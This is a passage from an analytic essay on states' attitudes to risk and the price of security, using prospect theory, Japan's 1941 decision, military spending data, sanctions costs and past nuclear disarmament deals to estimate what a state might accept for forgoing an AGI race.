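Now suppose a rival has reached 140, and the leaders have come to think their country should be at that level too. Staying at 100 is then a certain loss of 40. They prefer the coin flip, which offers an even chance of losing nothing or losing 80, and would want an extra 20 to turn it down. The possible incomes and the odds are the same as before, so no utility function that depends only on income, whatever its γ, could produce both answers.

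A state that sees itself falling behind should therefore be more willing to take the AGI gamble, even if it is growing richer. Negotiations could also change the payment a state would accept for giving up the gamble. A government that already thinks of AGI as its own will count giving it up as a loss and any payment as a gain, so it will ask for more than a government that never expected to have AGI.

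But fear of decline can produce the same behaviour without prospect theory. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) notes that, by the strict logic of power politics, a leading state in decline should attack a rising challenger while it still can. Authoritarian states in that position have preferred to do so, but no democracy had started such a war by 1992. In the model in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Kim and Morrow, 1992), rising states are generally more willing to fight if they are dissatisfied and more tolerant of risk, so the danger does not come only from the declining state.

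People also differ more than prospect theory allows. In *Who takes risks?*, Kowert and Hermann (1997) found that some people were especially willing to take risks for gains, while others were especially unlikely to take them when facing losses. They conclude that scholars of international conflict need to consider a leader's character as well as how the leader frames the choice.

Historical case studies are a weak test of states' attitudes to risk, partly because researchers tend to choose disasters. O'Neill observes that they might use prospect theory to explain Kennedy's failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs, but not his successful blockade of Cuba. Choosing an uncertain course also doesn't show that a leader likes risk, since a cautious leader will choose it too if the expected gain is large enough.

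### Japan's decision for war

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 was a well-documented gamble. According to HistoryNet, Japan had been fighting in China for four years and depended almost entirely on American oil. The United States wanted Japan to leave China and cut off the oil in the summer of 1941. Japan's leaders could either give way or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and risk war with a far stronger country. Wintrobe (2023), in *Why Did Japan Attack Pearl Harbor?*, writes that Japan's military leaders obviously knew they could not win such a war, and that historians most often explain the attack as irrational.

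Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, tested prospect theory on transcripts of the leaders' discussions. They coded the reference point each argument used and how risky the recommended policy was, and found that the two were correlated. The group came to see all its options as losses, and Levi and Whyte conclude that it chose war to avoid losses that otherwise seemed certain. This is better evidence than an explanation fitted to the outcome, but the influence could also run the other way, because a general who already wants war has a reason to describe peace as a loss.

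Russett (1967), in *Pearl Harbor*, had explained Japan's attack without assuming any special attitude to losses. He compares three courses open to Japan's leaders, weighting the value of each possible result by how likely they thought it was. The first was to accept the status quo, which they strongly disliked. The second was to seize only the European colonies. They would have been delighted to do this unopposed, but thought the United States would almost certainly intervene. The third course, attacking the American fleet as well, therefore had some appeal, since the fleet was vulnerable at Pearl Harbor and they wrongly believed that Americans would not fight a long war. The table illustrates this reasoning with invented values.

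| Course | Value if it goes well | Value if it goes badly | Chance it goes well | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | −80 | −80 | n/a | −80 |
| Attack the colonies only | 60 | −120 | 10% | −102 |
| Attack the colonies and the United States | 40 | −120 | 40% | −56 |

With these numbers, attacking the United States is the best choice if the chance of a short war is above 25%. On this account, the leaders misjudged American resolve. In a study for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, Jeffrey Record also thinks they underestimated that resolve and overestimated their own fighting ability.

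We cannot fully tell from the transcripts which explanation is right. Both assume that Japan's leaders found the status quo intolerable. Prospect theory also implies that they would have been more cautious if they had accepted their reduced position as normal, but we cannot test this. Russett's account is simpler, but an analyst who can choose the values after the event can make almost any decision look like the best one. O'Neill's objection also applies, because an empire in China, oil and national honour have no common unit. We therefore cannot calculate an average outcome and say that Japan took more risk than a risk-neutral state would have.

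Either way, the embargo made the gamble more attractive by worsening the outcome of restraint. A government that cuts off a rival's supply of advanced chips to stop its AGI programme could have the same effect, unless it also leaves the rival a tolerable way to hold back.

### One γ for a whole state

It is also doubtful that "Japan" made a choice the way an investor does. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, treats the Imperial Army as the decision maker. In *A High-Stakes Gamble*, a review of Eri Hotta's book on the decision, Jeff Kingston reports her view that the system was so complex that nobody felt responsible for starting the war.

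Even a group that decides in an orderly way may not behave as though it had a single γ. Suppose three ministers must decide what payment to accept for giving up an even chance of unlimited wealth. Their values of γ are 1.26 (from the happiness surveys), 1.53 (the pooled British value) and 2.19 (from insurance). The price is 2.7 times the country's present wealth if a majority can approve the deal, and 13 times if every minister has a veto. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed methods for measuring attitudes to risk and judged that current ones cannot accurately derive a group's preferences from data on its members.

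None of the studies of states produces a γ. No formula converts a state's position on a scale from safe to dangerous alliances into the value of a second trillion dollars. If Weitsman and Shambaugh are right, a state's attitude to risk can also change with its form of government, and if prospect theory is right, it can change when a rival pulls ahead. A government can still use a γ from household data to work out what it ought to accept on behalf of citizens who care about their incomes, but that γ is a poor forecast of what the government will accept. The lowest probability of success at which the government would gamble would be more useful for predicting this. That probability needs no units, but a government that expects to be paid for restraint has good reason to understate it.

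## How much wealth states give up for security

A government can misstate what it would want in return for restraint, but its budget is harder to fake. States give up income every year to pay for soldiers and weapons, and some accept much larger losses rather than abandon a weapons programme or depend on a rival.

### The share of income that goes on arms

The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, according to SIPRI. That is 2.5% of world output, the highest share since 2009 but low by Cold War standards. HumanProgress' *Military Spending Ratio Falling* puts the share at 6% in 1960 and 2.2% in 2017. Our World in Data's *Military spending as a share of GDP* (2025) notes that SIPRI has no world total before 1988 because Soviet data are missing, so the 1960 figure is probably rough. *Military Spending in the Post-Pandemic Era* (Clements, Gupta and Khamidova, 2021) weights every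 country equally, so missing data for any one country matters little. Its average fell from 3.6% of GDP in 1970–90 to 1.9% in 2010–19.

The share fell on average, but not in every country. Clements and colleagues sort 138 countries into three groups. In the largest, which includes the United States, China and Russia, the share levelled off at 2–2.5%. In 41 mostly developing countries it fell to just under 1%. In 20 countries with a lot of conflict it rose to about 5%. Countries were more likely to be in a low-spending group if they were politically stable, spent heavily on social programmes and had neighbours that spent little on arms.

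Since then many governments have rearmed. The table gives SIPRI's figures for military spending as a share of GDP.

| Country | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 3.7% | 40% |
| Israel | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Russia | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Saudi Arabia | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Germany | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| China | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Japan | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| World | 2.2% | 2.5% |

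Ukrainians give up less than 40% of their own income, because Ukraine's partners provided $52.2 billion for its state budget in 2025, equal to about a quarter of its GDP. Much of that money came as loans that will be repaid with the interest on frozen Russian assets. Even so, no other country comes near 40%.

In June 2025 the members of NATO agreed to raise their defense spending target from 2% of GDP to 5% by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core military spending, and the rest can go on related needs such as protecting infrastructure. Spain received an exemption, according to *Beware the Costs of the Global Rearmament Boom*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. SIPRI warns that the "related needs" category is vague and invites creative accounting, and mentions a reported Italian attempt to count a bridge to Sicily. Only two European members spent more than 3.5%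 in 2025. The target came partly from American pressure, so it may show what Europeans will pay to keep an ally as much as how threatened they feel by Russia.

Few governments raise taxes immediately to pay for a military build-up. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* studies large increases in military spending since the Second World War. The typical increase adds 2.7 percentage points of GDP to military spending over two and a half years, and governments borrow about two-thirds of the money. Public debt rises by about 7 percentage points of GDP within three years, or 14 in wartime, when social spending also falls. Some governments cut other spending early, as Britain is doing by reducing foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for its increase, according to the Center for Global Development's *From Peace Dividend to Defense Buildup*.

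Governments do not seem to be buying this protection mainly to protect future income. Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver (2026), in *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices*, find that within five years a war lowers output by about 7% where the fighting takes place. If the loss stayed at 7% for ten years, it would total 70% of one year's output. Spending an extra 2.7% of GDP a year on defense would then pay for itself only if it cut the yearly chance of war by almost 4 percentage points. Most countries that rearm in peacetime face a much lower risk of war than that. They must be paying largely to protect lives, territory and independence, unless the spending mostly serves the domestic interests that helped to set the size of nuclear arsenals.

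### How spending responds to income

If states wanted only a fixed amount of security, we might expect the share of income they spend on their militaries to fall as they grew richer. Economists test this with the income elasticity of military spending, the percentage by which spending rises when national income rises by 1% and nothing else changes. If a state spends 2% of its income on its military and its income then doubles, the share stays at 2% with an elasticity of 1, falls to about 1.5% with an elasticity of 0.6, and rises to about 2.8% with an elasticity of 1.5.

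Runje and Kotarski (2026), in *Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future*, estimate an elasticity of 0.84 for NATO members between 1990 and 2019. They compare each country with itself over time and remove the effects of anything that affected all members in the same year. The 95% confidence interval is 0.27 to 1.41, so their data are consistent with a falling, steady or rising share.

Douch and Solomon (2016), in *A dynamic panel analysis using SIPRI's extended military expenditure data*, find higher figures for 11 middle powers, including Canada, Italy and Sweden, between 1961 and 2014. Their long-run elasticities range from 1.2 to 2.0, depending on how they measure threat. They conclude that military power is partly a status good, which countries buy more eagerly as they get richer because it raises their standing. If so, more wealth would not satisfy their demand for military power.

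But these elasticities hold other government spending and foreign aid constant, and both usually grow with the economy. In Douch and Solomon's equations, military spending is negatively related to civilian spending and positively related to aid. If both grow in line with income, 1% more income raises military spending by 0.85% to 1.1% overall. That is close to Runje and Kotarski's figure, and it removes most of the evidence for a status good. Douch and Solomon's separate elasticities for the Cold War and the years after it are 0.6 and 1.5, and the same adjustment changes them to about 1.0 and 0.85.

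An elasticity a little below 1 cannot explain why the military share halved after the Cold War. At 0.84, the share would fall only from 3.6% to 3.2% if a country's income doubled. Most of the fall must have had other causes, most obviously that the world looked less dangerous.

*The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures* (Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett, 2012) estimates each country's chance of getting into a fatal military dispute and how its military spending changes with that chance. A rise of one percentage point in the chance goes with about 3% more military spending. A country that spends 2% of GDP on its military would go to about 2.7% if the chance rose by ten points. If the elasticity of military spending with respect to GDP is 1 or less, economic growth alone would not raise the share.

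Runje and Kotarski found that Russian military spending had no clear effect on alliance members' military spending, even after giving it more weight for countries closer to Moscow. This is less surprising given that their method removes the effect of any fear that all members shared in a given year, and their data stop in 2019, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They also found that members spent more when they had longer borders with countries outside the alliance.

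### What a steady share says about saturation

A state that spends a steady share of its income on its military spends more as it grows richer. A state that wanted only to keep its independence might do this too, so a steady share does not by itself show that states never get enough security.

McGuire (2002), in *Property distribution and configurations of sovereign states*, models how much a country must spend to avoid conquest. The country has to make conquest cost more than it is worth to an attacker or more than the attacker can afford. Suppose conquest would bring the attacker the equivalent of two years of the victim's surplus (its income above what its people need to survive), and the attacker must spend $20 to overcome every $1 of defence. The victim can make conquest unprofitable by spending 10% of its yearly surplus on defence. If its surplus doubles, so does the prize, and it must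 spend twice as much to stay equally safe. The elasticity of its defence spending with respect to its surplus is therefore 1, although its desire for security has not changed.

If the country instead makes itself too expensive for the attacker to conquer, it needs to spend one-twentieth of the attacker's surplus. Its military spending then rises with the attacker's growth but not with its own. So the same modest aim can produce an elasticity of 1 or 0, depending on which defence is cheaper.

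Diminishing returns to wealth make the elasticity harder still to interpret. As in Jones's model of AI risk, a richer state should be willing to pay more for each point of safety. Suppose 1% more military spending removes a% of the remaining risk of destruction, and that being destroyed has a value of zero. For a rich state with γ above 1 that spends only a small part of its income on arms, the best policy has

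income elasticity ≈ γ / (1 + a)

An elasticity of 1 could mean that γ is 2 and a is 1, or that γ is 1.5 and a is 0.5. In the first case, the returns to both wealth and military spending diminish faster. If rivals grow and arm at the same pace, so that only the ratio between the two sides' forces matters, the elasticity rises to about γ. The state then spends a growing share of its income and ends up no safer.

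Habit and rules also keep military spending steady as a share of GDP. China's military budget grew by 62% in real terms between 2016 and 2025 while its share of GDP stayed at about 1.7%, which may reflect a budgeting rule as much as a judgement about danger. NATO's target is a share of GDP, so a member that exactly meets it every year will have an elasticity of 1 however serious it thinks the threat is.

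There is some sign that military spending levels off in the long run as incomes rise. Our World in Data's *Long-run trends in military spending and personnel* reports that world military spending per person, after inflation, had stayed roughly constant since 1960. Income per person about tripled over the same period. If the income elasticity of military spending had been 0.84 and the danger had not changed, spending per person should have risen about two and a half times. Either security became less valuable at the margin or the world became safer, and we cannot tell which from the totals. The early part of the series is also doubtful because Soviet data are missing.

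### Weapons programmes under sanctions

Military budgets leave out what a state loses when others punish it for arming. North Korea is the extreme case. After its nuclear and missile tests, the UN Security Council banned most of its exports in 2016 and 2017. South Korea's central bank used intelligence about the North's farms, mines and factories to estimate that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018. The economist Jihee Kim and colleagues used satellite images of night lights to see which regions dimmed when sanctions hit the goods they made. They combined this with a model of trade and estimated in 2023 that sanctions had cut real income by about 15%. Their figure is larger because it compares North Korea with what it would have been without sanctions, while the central bank compares one year with the next.

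Iran's official military budget was only 2.1% of GDP in 2025, though SIPRI notes that oil revenue outside the budget pays for parts of its drone and missile programmes. Sanctions over its nuclear programme have cost it far more. Orkideh Gharehgozli (2017) estimated the loss with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries' GDP that had tracked Iran's before sanctions tightened in 2011. Within about three years, Iran's GDP was more than 17% below that average. Dario Laudati and Hashem Pesaran used newspaper coverage to measure the intensity of sanctions from 1989 to 2019, and concluded that Iran's economy would have grown by 4–5% a year without them instead of 3%. Growing at 4% rather than 3% for thirty years would have made the economy a third larger.

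Iran's nuclear programme was worth at least 17% of GDP to its government only if the government had expected the loss and believed that stopping the programme would end it. The United States also had sanctions on Iran for other reasons, including its support for armed groups abroad, and a government that doubts that sanctions will end gains little by giving in. Most of the loss also fell on people other than the rulers. As selectorate theory would predict, a government that depends on a small coalition can protect its supporters while everyone else gets poorer. The persistence of these programmes is therefore good evidence that economic loss alone may not stop a determined regime, but it does not show how much wealth the country as a whole would give up for security.

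### Russia since 2022

Russia's losses are hard to measure. In January 2022, a month before the invasion, the IMF expected its economy to grow by 2.8% that year and 2.1% the next. Official figures show that it shrank by a little over 1% and then grew by about 4%, which left it about 2% smaller at the end of 2023 than the forecast implied. A US Treasury official, using the data available in December 2023, put the gap at more than 5%. The economy grew by about 4% again in 2024, and most of the gap closed.

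GDP doesn't show the full cost of the war, because it counts a tank as output just as it counts a tractor. An economy can therefore grow while civilians have less to consume. Military spending is a better guide to that loss. It rose from roughly 4% of Russia's GDP in 2021 to 7.5% in 2025, so Russians now give up an extra 3.5% or so of GDP a year. SIPRI estimates that Russia spent $190 billion on its military in 2025, of which that extra share is almost $90 billion. The money also buys less under sanctions, because Russia has to import components through third countries at higher prices. Western governments also froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, about a sixth of Russia's yearly output before the war. None of these figures includes the dead, or what the soldiers and the hundreds of thousands of emigrants would have produced.

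People disagree about what Russia wanted in return. If its leaders were seeking safety from NATO, the losses are what Russia gave up for security. If they wanted territory or a place in history, the losses are better evidence of how unbounded rulers' ambitions can be.

### Europe's break with Russian gas

Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's imported gas in 2021 and less than 20% in 2024. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to end imports of Russian liquefied gas by the end of 2026 and of pipeline gas by the autumn of 2027. They did so mainly because dependence on Russian gas had allowed Moscow to put pressure on the EU.

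In March 2022 Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated what a sudden stop to Russian energy imports would cost Germany. The simplest calculation multiplies gas's share of the economy by the fraction of gas lost, so if gas accounts for 1% of spending and 30% of it is lost, the cost is 0.3% of GDP. The true cost is higher because each remaining unit becomes more valuable as gas gets scarcer. How much higher depends on how easily firms can switch fuels or import gas-intensive goods. Allowing for this, they put the loss at between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. Some German industrialists predicted much worse. Germany ended up cutting its gas use by about a fifth and avoided a deep recession.

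European governments set aside far more than that to protect households and firms from high energy prices, about €650 billion between September 2021 and early 2023, according to the think tank Bruegel. But most of that money moved from European taxpayers to European consumers, so the total doesn't measure what Europe lost. Europe lost the output its factories didn't produce and the extra money it paid to foreign suppliers.

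Russia itself cut off most of its pipeline gas to Europe in 2022, so Europe accepted only part of that winter's losses for the sake of security. The later decision not to go back to Russian gas is better evidence of what Europeans will pay for autonomy, and its yearly cost is much smaller because they have now built other sources of supply.

### Selling AI chips to a rival

In the chip trade with China, the United States has moved in the other direction, accepting some risk to its security in return for money. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies from selling China their most advanced AI chips, arguing that these would help China's armed forces. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, made weaker chips for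 China that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted one of these chips, the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and orders it could no longer use.

The administration reversed itself that summer. In August it agreed to license the H20 for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 for 25%. A January 2026 rule required officials to judge each application individually, required independent testing in the United States, and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia's newest chips still could not be sold to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government arranged to take its share as a tariff when the chips pass through the country on their way from Taiwan.

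If Chinese companies bought $20 billion of these chips a year, the government would collect $5 billion, which is less than 0.02% of American GDP and about half of 1% of the military budget. Anyone who thought the chips could decide a race to AGI would probably not sell them for so little, and officials did not present the money as the main reason for the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that China should get enough American chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Trump said the sales would support American jobs and protect national security. On Lutnick's view, selling the weaker chips makes the United States more secure, so the sales sacrifice little security. His critics think the sales help a rival catch up. Because the two sides disagree about how the sales affect security, the deal is weak evidence of how much income either would give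 up for a safer country.

China has also given up useful computing power to become less dependent on American suppliers. Its officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, partly to build up domestic chipmakers.

### Small payments and large ones

States at peace mostly spend between 1% and 3% of GDP on their armed forces. States under threat spend 4% or 5%. Russia, which is at war, spends 7.5%, and Ukraine spends 40%. Our World in Data puts Japan's military spending in 1944 at 99% of GDP. No fixed rate of trading income for arms fits all these cases.

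A state's spending on security can change this much without any change in its values. Suppose a government thinks conquest would be as bad as losing twenty years of national income. Removing a 0.1% yearly risk of conquest is then worth 2% of its income each year, while removing a 2% yearly risk is worth 40%. The government values each point of risk equally, but would pay twenty times as much in the second case because the risk is twenty times as large. Low spending on security therefore doesn't show that a state cares little about avoiding conquest, just as spending 1% of its income on fire insurance doesn't show that a household values its house at only 1% of its income.

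Peacetime budgets are therefore a poor guide to how much a government would want in return for leaving itself exposed. If it trusted its rivals to give up AGI too, and expected its yearly risk of conquest to rise by only 0.1 percentage points, 2% of national income would cover the lost security. If it expected a rival to keep pursuing AGI in secret and raise that risk by two percentage points, it would want 40% of national income every year for as long as the danger lasted. This assumes it could still spend the money after a conquest, and it would want more if it could not.

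## What states have accepted for giving up weapons

Several governments have given up a military option in return for compensation, and the terms are on record. Most of these deals cost the buyers little, but such low prices may not apply to paying a state to forgo AGI. A state may settle for little because it already feels safe, because the weapon would have been of little use to it, or because it has been threatened.

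### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, about 2,500 shorter-range tactical ones, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers. The tactical warheads had gone to Russia by May 1992. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to hand over the strategic ones as well (Pifer 2011, *The Trilateral Process*).

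Russia promised fuel rods for Ukraine's nuclear power stations to make up for the uranium in the strategic warheads. Press reports at the time valued the fuel at about $1 billion. Russia also wrote off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt in return for the tactical warheads. The United States promised at least $175 million for dismantling missiles and silos, and by March it planned to give $700 million in all, including money for economic reform. Using the highest of these figures, Ukraine received about $2.2 billion, or 4% of its 1994 GDP.

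Ukraine also wanted protection and proposed a treaty of security guarantees. American officials refused because they did not want to put a treaty to the Senate. They offered "assurances" instead, a deliberately weaker word. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance", so the Americans stated for the negotiating record that they meant "assurance". In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. The United States conceded little by promising this because it had already made the same commitments elsewhere.

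The last nuclear warhead left Ukraine in June 1996, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Polskie Radio (2025) judges that the other signatories of the Budapest Memorandum did too little to stop Russia.

Ukraine settled for so little partly because the arsenal would have been very hard to maintain. Soon after independence, senior officers of the rocket army told foreign and defence ministry officials what an independent force would need. The warheads lasted only 10 to 15 years, many of the missiles would wear out by the end of the 1990s, and Ukraine had no test site. An independent force would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was collapsing. Both governments said the missiles could not be launched without orders from Moscow as well as Kyiv. If keeping the weapons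 would have cost $10 billion, giving them up saved Ukraine almost a fifth of a year's GDP, several times what anyone paid it to disarm.

Ukraine's government did not publicise this review, and Pifer suggests that doing so might have weakened its bargaining position. Russia also would not say publicly that it was paying for the tactical warheads, because it feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. Anyone paying states to hold back on AGI would have a similar reason to hide what the first state received.

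### Libya's way out of sanctions

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Libya had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's network but was still years from a nuclear weapon.

Nobody paid Libya to disarm, but the United States began easing its sanctions in April 2004. In August 2003, Libya had agreed to pay $2.7 billion, about a tenth of its GDP, to the families of people killed in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. That payment was meant to end sanctions over the bombing and was not part of disarming, but it suggests how much Gaddafi wanted sanctions to end. Libya's oil industry depended on American equipment, and its managers had been searching junkyards for spare parts. Gaddafi also faced Islamist attacks and discontent in the army, so reviving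 the oil industry would help him stay in power. Throughout the talks, his officials asked for promises that the United States wanted to change Libya's policies and not its government.

It is hard to say how much the threat of force mattered. Libya agreed to give up its weapons programmes six days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein, and the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq. But Libya had offered to do so in secret talks in 1999, and *The Libyan Debate* (2017) points out that the administration set Libya no deadline and made no explicit threat. In October 2003 the United States and its allies had stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made its nuclear programme hard to deny.

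The reassurances Gaddafi had received did not protect him in 2011, when Libyans rebelled, NATO bombed his forces, and rebels killed him. *Why Was Muammar Qadhafi Really Removed* argues that Western governments were pursuing regime change and gave Arab allies the most visible roles to disguise it.

### Reactors and oil for North Korea

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme. The freeze covered a working reactor, two larger ones under construction and an unfinished plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, according to KEDO, the international consortium that carried out the deal. In return, North Korea was to get two modern power reactors by 2003, and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

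Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project* puts the estimated cost of the reactors at $4.6 billion, of which South Korea was to pay 70%. North Korea's income is hard to measure, but South Korea's central bank put it at about $21 billion in 1994. By that estimate, the reactors were worth 22% of a year's income, or a little over 2% a year for ten years.

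North Korea received much less. The reactor project had cost $1.56 billion by the time it ended, according to South Korean figures reported by Nuclear Engineering International. The reactors were 34.5% complete when KEDO cancelled them in May 2006, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. They never generated electricity, so only the oil was of much use to North Korea. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2009) puts American spending on the oil and KEDO's running costs at $404 million, about 2% of North Korea's income for one year. The United States got a freeze of about eight years in return.

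In October 2002 KEDO stopped the oil after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and tested a bomb in 2006. The secret enrichment suggests that North Korea had never fully given up the option of building weapons, but the other side was also behind on its commitments. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the promised reactors would not be finished until well beyond 2010, and that American officials had to find money every year for oil whose cost had risen from $30 million to over $100 million. PBS (2003) reported that North Korea gave the unfinished reactors as its reason for resuming weapons work. A second deal, which traded oil for disabling the same site, began in 2007 and collapsed in 2009, when North Korea tested another bomb.

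### Iran, from the 2015 deal to the 2026 war

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to get rid of 98% of its enriched uranium, take two-thirds of its centrifuges out of use and accept closer inspection. The main limits were to last 10 to 15 years. In return, the other countries lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. The US Treasury estimated that this gave Iran access to a little over $50 billion of its own money frozen abroad, about 12% of its GDP. Iran could also sell much more oil, and its economy grew by about 12% the next year. This was the largest payment in any of these cases, but it cost the other countries little because they were returning Iran's own money and letting it trade.

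President Trump left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran was keeping to it. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. They went to war with Iran again in February 2026, and Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026) reports that Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as a key reason.

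The United States and Iran reached an interim deal in June 2026. Under its main terms, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (WPLG, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). Iran would also reopen the Strait of Hormuz and be free to sell its oil (Deccan Chronicle, *Interim US-Iran Deal Leaves Tehran's Nuclear Future Unresolved*, 2026). The two governments gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a full agreement. If they succeeded, Iran might get a $300 billion reconstruction fund (Today.Az, *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival*, 2026).

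That sum is most of Iran's annual GDP and six times what the Treasury estimated the 2015 deal released. But the fund was only a proposal, and much of the money would go toward repairing war damage, so the difference does not show that Iran's price had risen sixfold.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa had built six atomic bombs by 1989, when F.W. de Klerk became president and decided to dismantle them. At the time, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Soviet threat was fading. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in 1993. He said the deterrent had become "superfluous" and an obstacle to better foreign relations. Critics suspect his government also did not want to leave the bombs to an African National Congress government.

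Nobody paid South Africa to give up its nuclear weapons. Other countries lifted their sanctions mainly because apartheid ended. South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium from the bombs and later resisted American requests to give it up, so it retained part of its ability to rebuild them.

### Why the payments were low

| Country | What it gave up | What it got | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
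| South Africa, 1989–91 | Six bombs | No payment | 0% |
| Ukraine, 1994 | About 1,900 strategic and 2,500 tactical warheads | Fuel, debt relief, aid, assurances | About 4% |
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production, for about eight years | Oil, two unfinished reactors | 22% promised in reactors, about 2% received in oil |
| Libya, 2003 | Nuclear and chemical programmes, longer-range missiles | An end to American sanctions | No payment |
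| Iran, 2015 | Most of its enriched uranium and centrifuges, for a time | Its own frozen money, freer trade | About 12%, plus trade |

Low payments might mean that these governments already had almost as much security as they wanted. They might also mean that the governments had little chance of a usable weapon, or expected to suffer if they went on trying to get one. A simple formula separates these explanations:

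smallest acceptable payment = q × B − K − P

Here B is the value of a usable weapon to the government, q is the chance of getting or keeping one, K is the cost of the programme, and P is the punishment the government expects if it continues.

Suppose one government values a weapon at 40% of a year's GDP. It has a 30% chance of getting the weapon, and would spend 6% of GDP on the programme and lose 4% to sanctions. Its expected net gain is 2% of GDP, so it will settle for a payment of that size. Another government values the weapon at only 2% of GDP but is certain to get it at no cost. It will also settle for 2%, although the first government values the weapon twenty times as much.

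Only South Africa clearly fits the first explanation. It had working bombs and gave them up without compensation once it felt safer, as one would expect of a state near the ceiling on security, though the wish to end its isolation also played a part. Ukraine did not feel safe from Russia, but its q was low and its K was high. For Libya, P was the continuing loss from sanctions, and q was also low. The two governments that kept their options open, North Korea and Iran, do not seem to have been satisfied with the security they had.

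The formula suggests that what states have accepted for giving up weapons would be too little for the leading AI powers. The United States and China each think they have a good chance of developing AGI, expect to make money along the way and would be hard to punish.

### The states that never settled

These cases are also a biased sample, because a price is recorded only when a state accepts it. Suppose seven states would need 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64% of GDP to disarm, and nobody will offer more than 5%. Three of them settle for an average of 2.3%, while the average needed by all seven is 18%. A historian who looked only at the completed deals would underestimate the average price by a factor of almost eight.

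Israel, India and Pakistan are among the missing cases. In 1968 American officials tried to make signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition of selling Phantom jets to Israel, but President Johnson let the sale go ahead without a signature. India sought protection from the nuclear powers in the 1960s, did not get guarantees it could rely on, and refused to sign the treaty, which it called discriminatory. After India's tests in May 1998, President Clinton offered Pakistan aid and military equipment if it did not test in response, but Pakistan tested within weeks. Nawaz Sharif, its prime minister at the time, has since said the offer was worth $5 billion, about 8% of Pakistan's GDP. If he is right, Pakistan turned down that much, and nobody knows how much it would have accepted.

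The sample also leaves out some cases where the price was low, such as Sweden, which ended its plans for a bomb in the 1960s without being paid. Including Sweden would lower the average price but would not help estimate what a determined state would demand.

### Civilian technology in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offers the same terms to all states without nuclear weapons. They promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return Article IV promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament, though without a deadline.

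*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how this bargain came about. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots, so the superpowers added the promises about civilian technology to win them over. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

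The historian Dane Swango disputes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a trade of civilian nuclear help for giving up weapons. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping countries that signed, and was willing to help some that did not. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential to persuading other countries to accept the treaty. After India's test in 1974, most suppliers did make their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, which made it more like an exchange. In 2008, however, India got access to civilian nuclear trade without giving up its weapons, which weakened the bargain for everyone else.

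It is also unclear how much the technology contributed to restraint, since many countries had American protection and therefore less need for a bomb. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, because the same knowledge is useful for building them. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a continuing debate about whether the arrangement has done more harm than good. Offering AI technology as compensation would carry the same risk if it brought the recipient closer to AGI.

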